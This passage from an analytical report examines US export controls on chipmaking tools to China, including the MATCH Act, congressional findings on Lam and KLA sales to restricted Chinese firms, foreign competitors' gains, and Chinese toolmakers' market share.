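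Parts of the original bill would have helped Lam and KLA by cutting Chinese toolmakers off from US and allied components, making it harder for Naura, AMEC and Skyverse to build competing machines. The narrower version puts most of its new burdens on foreign companies, which is much closer to what US toolmakers have asked for. Micron, the US memory maker, supports the bill and stands to benefit from it, since its competitors CXMT and YMTC will find it harder to expand if they can't get foreign tools.

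### The route through the defence bill

Few bills of this kind pass on their own. So in July 2026, supporters tried to attach the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. China's government denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

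House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three measures in the defense bill, and the measures now needed only Tim Scott's approval, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), a secondhand account that drew partly on Bloomberg's reporting. Scott, a Republican, chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. He signalled his support for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quoted Politico.

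Faisal described the MATCH Act at this stage as a restriction on ASML and Tokyo Electron that kept the 150-day deadline. The foreign companies would need US permission to service restricted tools in China but would not face an outright ban, which is consistent with the narrower version from April. The exact effect on Lam and KLA depends on the final text, which congressional leaders had not released as of 4 December.

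As of 5 December 2026 the MATCH Act was not law. Congressional leaders can still remove it from the defence bill before the final votes. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to have an AI chip bill removed from that year's defence package. If Congress keeps the MATCH Act in the bill and Trump signs it in December, the allies' 150 days will run out in May 2027.

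## Does the evidence support the toolmakers or their critics?

The evidence best supports the toolmakers' complaint that US companies lost sales to listed Chinese firms while foreign companies kept selling to them. There is less evidence that the controls have sped up Chinese toolmaking, and very little that they have left US companies short of research money. The critics are right that tools bought for mature chips can help make advanced ones, but nobody has published figures on how often this happens.

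### The House inquiry

The most detailed public information on who buys the tools comes from a bipartisan inquiry in Congress. In November 2024 the House Select Committee on China (2024) wrote to Wallace asking for KLA's 30 largest Chinese customers, all its export licence applications since January 2021 and the number of each model it had shipped to China. The committee opened the same inquiry into Lam, Applied Materials, ASML and Tokyo Electron. In its letter to Wallace, it also rejected the argument that tighter controls would damage the industry, pointing to toolmakers' record share prices and revenue.

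Lam missed the first deadline for answering, 1 December, and then a later one it had requested. In February 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) told Archer that Lam still hadn't answered many of its questions, and warned that it might compel the company to produce documents. The committee made the complaint public the same day in *Select Committee on China Calls Out Lam Research* (2025). Lam must have supplied its data eventually, because the committee later credited all five companies with cooperating.

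*Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on China, found that the five companies sold $38 billion of tools and services in China in fiscal 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Every toolmaker's 30 largest customers in the country included the same five restricted Chinese firms: SMIC, YMTC, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn. The committee linked the last three to Huawei's network of chip factories.

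### Two ways to count sales to restricted firms

The committee called a firm restricted if the firm, or a known parent or affiliate, was on any of three US lists: the Entity List, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, or a Treasury list that limits investment. Only the Entity List requires a seller to get a licence, so a sale to a "restricted" firm may not have needed one. BIS also approved many sales that did need a licence. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024, and BIS approved 110 and refused 22.

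The committee then counted sales in two ways. The first count includes a sale only if the buyer was already on a list when it bought. The second includes every sale to a firm that was on a list by February 2025, even if the US added the firm after the sale. Suppose Lam sold a machine to SwaySure in March 2024. BIS didn't list SwaySure until that December, so the sale would appear only in the second count.

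Restricted firms accounted for close to 4% of Lam's worldwide revenue from fiscal 2022 to early 2025, compared with about 2% for Applied Materials and 1% for KLA. The Applied figure isn't quite comparable, because Applied used the lists as they stood in November 2024 and left out affiliates. The restricted firms' share of Lam's revenue reached 7.5% in fiscal 2023 and then fell to around 3%.

The second count moved in the opposite direction. The dollar figures in the first and third rows below are estimates based on the committee's percentages and Lam's reported China revenue.

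| Lam's sales in China | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| To firms already restricted | about $1.3bn (29%) | about $0.4bn (7%) |
| To firms restricted by February 2025 | $1.7bn (39%) | $3.7bn (59%) |
| Difference: firms restricted only after the sale | about $0.4bn | about $3.3bn |

The committee inferred that Lam "may have shifted some sales" from listed firms to others taking over their role. It said it had not examined whether the toolmakers complied with export controls and was not alleging that any of them had broken the law.

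The timing fits the inference, but the amounts only partly do. Sales to firms already on a list fell by about $0.9 billion, while sales to firms that the US listed later rose by about $2.9 billion. Even if every lost dollar had moved to a substitute, about two-thirds of the increase would have come from elsewhere. New fabs need many tools at once, and these firms might have ordered them regardless of what happened to SMIC or YMTC. The committee didn't publish sales by customer and tool, the data needed to distinguish substitution from ordinary growth.

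It is also unclear how much Lam could have known. Its fiscal 2024 ended in June, and the committee's leaders didn't warn the Commerce Department about SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn until October. But Bloomberg had reported a year earlier that Taiwanese companies were helping Huawei with chip plants in China, so a careful seller would have had reason to ask who was behind a new fab.

Each toolmaker told the committee that it complied with export controls or had adequate procedures for doing so. Some also said that customers outside China had cut their spending in 2023, which let the toolmakers ship orders that Chinese customers had placed in 2021 and 2022. That may explain why sales to China rose, but not why so much of Lam's increase went to firms that the US later listed. When Reuters asked for comment on the report, KLA declined and Lam did not respond, according to TRT Balkan's *US lawmakers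 call for broader bans on chipmaking tool sales to China* (2025).

### Have foreign rivals taken the lost sales?

The combined sales of Lam, KLA and Applied Materials to firms already on a list fell by 56% between fiscal 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. In 2024 Tokyo Electron sold such firms $1.23 billion and ASML sold them $2.98 billion, and the two companies' combined total had more than tripled in two years. (An endnote in the committee's report attaches the American decline to the other count, which contradicts the main text and looks like a slip.)

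Lam and KLA together got 20% of their 2024 revenue from firms that were on a list by February 2025, and ASML and Tokyo Electron got 19%, so the two pairs depended on these customers about equally. But firms that were already on a list when they bought provided only 2% of the American pair's revenue, against 9% of the foreign pair's. Once the US lists a Chinese firm, American companies seem to lose most of its business while foreign companies keep much of theirs.

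The foreign companies didn't necessarily take $4.2 billion from American ones. ASML barely competes with Lam and KLA. Tokyo Electron does, but its $1.23 billion may include machines for coating and developing wafers, which are outside Lam's and KLA's main businesses. American sales to listed firms fell by about $1 billion over the two years, and some of that business may have gone to Chinese toolmakers or disappeared.

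McGuire (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Protecting the Foundation* that allied companies had replaced US suppliers at several advanced Chinese fabs. He cited a recent congressional investigation, so his testimony isn't fully independent evidence. The foreign advantage may also have started to shrink. ASML and Tokyo Electron sold less to listed firms in early 2025 than in 2024, though more than in 2022, and the head of Tokyo Electron's US business told Reuters that the industry's sales in China were falling, partly because of new rules.

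Customs data can't settle the question, because US companies also ship to China from their Asian factories. China's imports of chipmaking tools from Singapore rose to $5.7 billion in 2025 and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. These totals don't separate American companies' tools from their rivals'.

Unilateral rules do seem to have moved some American production abroad. In *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024), Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that the three US toolmakers' equipment sales in China were 1.6 times direct US exports there in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. He quoted Wallace telling analysts in 2020 that a new US rule would affect the tools KLA made in California, one of its three main manufacturing sites. Allen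 concluded that the controls had probably encouraged the companies to ship from elsewhere.

These figures support the complaint about unequal rules, but the committee used them to argue for stricter rules on ASML and Tokyo Electron rather than looser ones for US companies.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese toolmaking?

Archer told investors in 2025 that Chinese toolmakers had grown because the controls left some fabs with no other supplier. Allen's main reply to this kind of argument is that China was trying to replace foreign tools long before the 2022 rules. A 2006 state plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology. A 2015 roadmap set targets for Chinese companies to supply half of the process equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre chips before 2020, and 30% of the equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre chips before 2025. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021.

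Allen also found that research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers was growing very fast before the 2022 controls and grew somewhat more slowly afterwards. This weakens the claim that the controls caused the boom, but it doesn't prove that they slowed it, because Chinese fabs were stockpiling foreign machines at the time and may have postponed buying local ones. The figures also leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which don't publish accounts.

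American policy did make China more determined. Allen himself described how YMTC began removing American suppliers in 2019, with more than 800 people working on it full time. No significant US controls applied to the company yet, but its managers were reacting to what the US had done to the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and might do to them. If fear of future rules is enough to make a fab look for local suppliers, relaxing the current rules won't restore its old relationship with American suppliers.

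Allen's data end in 2024, and Chinese companies have gained market share since. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, their share of world sales rose from under 3% in 2019 to almost 9% in 2024 in etch and cleaning tools, and from 2% to 7% in deposition tools. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) puts the 2025 shares at 10.2% in etch and cleaning and 9.8% in deposition. In 2025, the first year after the December 2024 rules, Chinese companies gained share in etch and cleaning at about their earlier pace of roughly one percentage point a year. In deposition they gained 2.4 points, more than double their earlier pace.

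One year of fast growth in one category is weak evidence that the controls had an effect. Shares of the world market also depend on how much China is buying. CSET's data don't record where each tool was sold, and they exclude tools that a conglomerate makes only for its own use.

Inside China the change looks larger. Chinese tools made up about 35% of those installed at fabs there in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier, according to Wang's *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (2026). South Korea's *Electronic Times* (2026) reported the same 35% from the Chinese research firm Jiwei, but said Chinese tools accounted for only 23% of Chinese companies' spending on new equipment. The share of spending, which matters more to Lam and KLA, is probably lower because Chinese machines tend to be cheaper.

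KLA seems much safer than Lam. CSET didn't find process control among the categories in which China gained world share between 2019 and 2024, and McGuire testified that the five leading foreign toolmakers still supplied all of the most advanced inspection and measuring tools. *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*, in Tom's Hardware, put the domestic share in measuring tools at "around 255", presumably a misprint for 25%. Even 25% is hard to believe as a share of spending. The same article put Chinese companies' share of lithography in China at 18%, but Dohmen and Feldgoise found that they had only 0.2% of the world lithography market. The article was probably counting machines, including simple ones.

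Lam still has a large lead. CSET found that US companies held 59% of the world market for dry etch tools in 2024, four percentage points less than in 2019, and that their share of deposition tools had barely changed. Chinese companies had less than 1% of the market for atomic layer deposition, the most precise kind of deposition. Chinese toolmakers have also found it easier to win orders than to make money from them. Nine of the ten listed companies increased their revenue by between 14% and 49% in the first half of 2026, but most didn't improve their gross margins, according to *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026).

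The controls probably helped Chinese toolmakers win customers. CSET thought it almost certain that they had raised demand for local tools, and Chinese industry insiders agreed in Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026). But China's government has also spent heavily on the industry and, according to Tom's Hardware, unofficially requires chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. A worldwide shortage of tools has recently given fabs another reason to buy local. None of the market-share figures can show how much each of these causes contributed. The controls have also hurt Chinese toolmakers by cutting many of them off from American parts and engineers.

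The House committee accepts Archer's premise that toolmakers improve by working with busy fabs, but uses it to argue for broader controls. It says narrow controls let Chinese companies replace one type of tool at a time while foreign machines keep the rest of the fab running. If the US and its allies blocked every type at once, the committee argues, Chinese companies would have to master all of them, with fewer working fabs to learn in. That is plausible as long as lithography and inspection tools remain hard to replace. But China already has suppliers of etch and deposition tools for mature chips, so a ban on those could give Naura and AMEC most of Lam's remaining customers.

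### Has lost revenue starved research?

Both companies spend more on research than they did before the controls, according to their annual reports.

| | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lam, research and development | $1.6bn | $1.9bn | $2.1bn |
| Lam, net profit | $4.6bn | $3.8bn | $5.4bn |
| KLA, research and development | $1.1bn | $1.3bn | $1.4bn |
| KLA, net profit | $3.3bn | $2.8bn | $4.1bn |

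Profits fell in fiscal 2024 because of the slump outside China, but Lam raised its research spending anyway.

The companies might have spent even more on research without the controls. Lam spent about 10% of its revenue on research in fiscal 2023. If the controls reduced its sales by $2.5 billion in calendar 2023, the top of its forecast, then spending the same share of those lost sales on research would have made its budget about $250 million, or roughly one-seventh, larger. That estimate is generous, because the forecast was probably too high and a company with billions in profit can pay for a promising project without extra sales.

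The House committee's proposed ban on selling most tools anywhere in China would be a much bigger shock, since China provides about a third of Lam's revenue. Critics reply that the demand would move elsewhere, and the committee quoted Wallace's remark in October 2022 that customers who chose not to invest in China would "move that investment to where they could do it." But he was talking about customers who could choose where to build, and SMIC doesn't have the option of building its next fab in Arizona.

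The critics' reply is strongest for advanced chips, since TSMC or Samsung would presumably build whatever capacity China couldn't. It is weaker for mature chips. Allen noted that many companies outside China are wary of investing in them because they expect Chinese overcapacity, so tools that Chinese mature fabs couldn't buy might go unsold. The research argument is therefore weak against existing US controls but stronger against a ban that covers mature fabs.

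Allen also replied that selling China nuclear submarines would bring American shipyards plenty of money for research, yet nobody thinks that is a good reason to do it. The example shows that revenue can't justify every sale, but it is little help in judging the sale of a 28-nanometre etch tool, which is far less dangerous and which China can increasingly buy at home.

### Do mature-chip sales build advanced capacity?

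Critics worry that a mature fab can buy a tool that also works for advanced chips, then move the tool or upgrade the production line it is on. Huali's Fab 6, a mature plant reportedly preparing for 7-nanometre production, is the clearest case so far. McGuire argued that lists of named companies can't keep up with China's building programme and complex corporate structures, and that only country-wide limits would work.

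The committee's own evidence is mostly about ASML. After the Dutch government restricted three of ASML's newest immersion lithography models in 2023, Chinese chipmakers nearly tripled their orders for an older one, supposedly for mature fabs. That model can also make 7-nanometre chips, though less efficiently. American Affairs explained that printing such small features with older machines takes several rounds of patterning, which also requires advanced etch and deposition. Lam's etch and deposition tools therefore matter too.

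But the committee didn't trace any Lam or KLA machine from a mature fab to an advanced line. It said that Chinese fabs could divert tools and might be doing so. It also reported that China's capacity for advanced logic chips had grown only a little since 2020 and remained a small share of the world's, even though China had bought billions of dollars' worth of tools for mature fabs. Either most of those tools are making mature chips, or something else, perhaps lithography or memory, is holding advanced production back.

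One practical reason to keep the sales is that they bring in revenue the toolmakers might not replace elsewhere. Another is that mature chips go into cars, appliances and industrial machines around the world. The committee acknowledged the risk of disrupting supply and suggested that the US could let companies keep servicing existing mature fabs that pose no major security risk. It also proposed that toolmakers inspect their customers' fabs, report shipments to BIS and fit some machines with location trackers. Those measures would cost Lam and KLA far less than a ban and would produce the evidence on diversion that both sides lack. They would work better against a fab that secretly moves a machine than against one like Fab 6, which can change the chips it makes without moving its machines.
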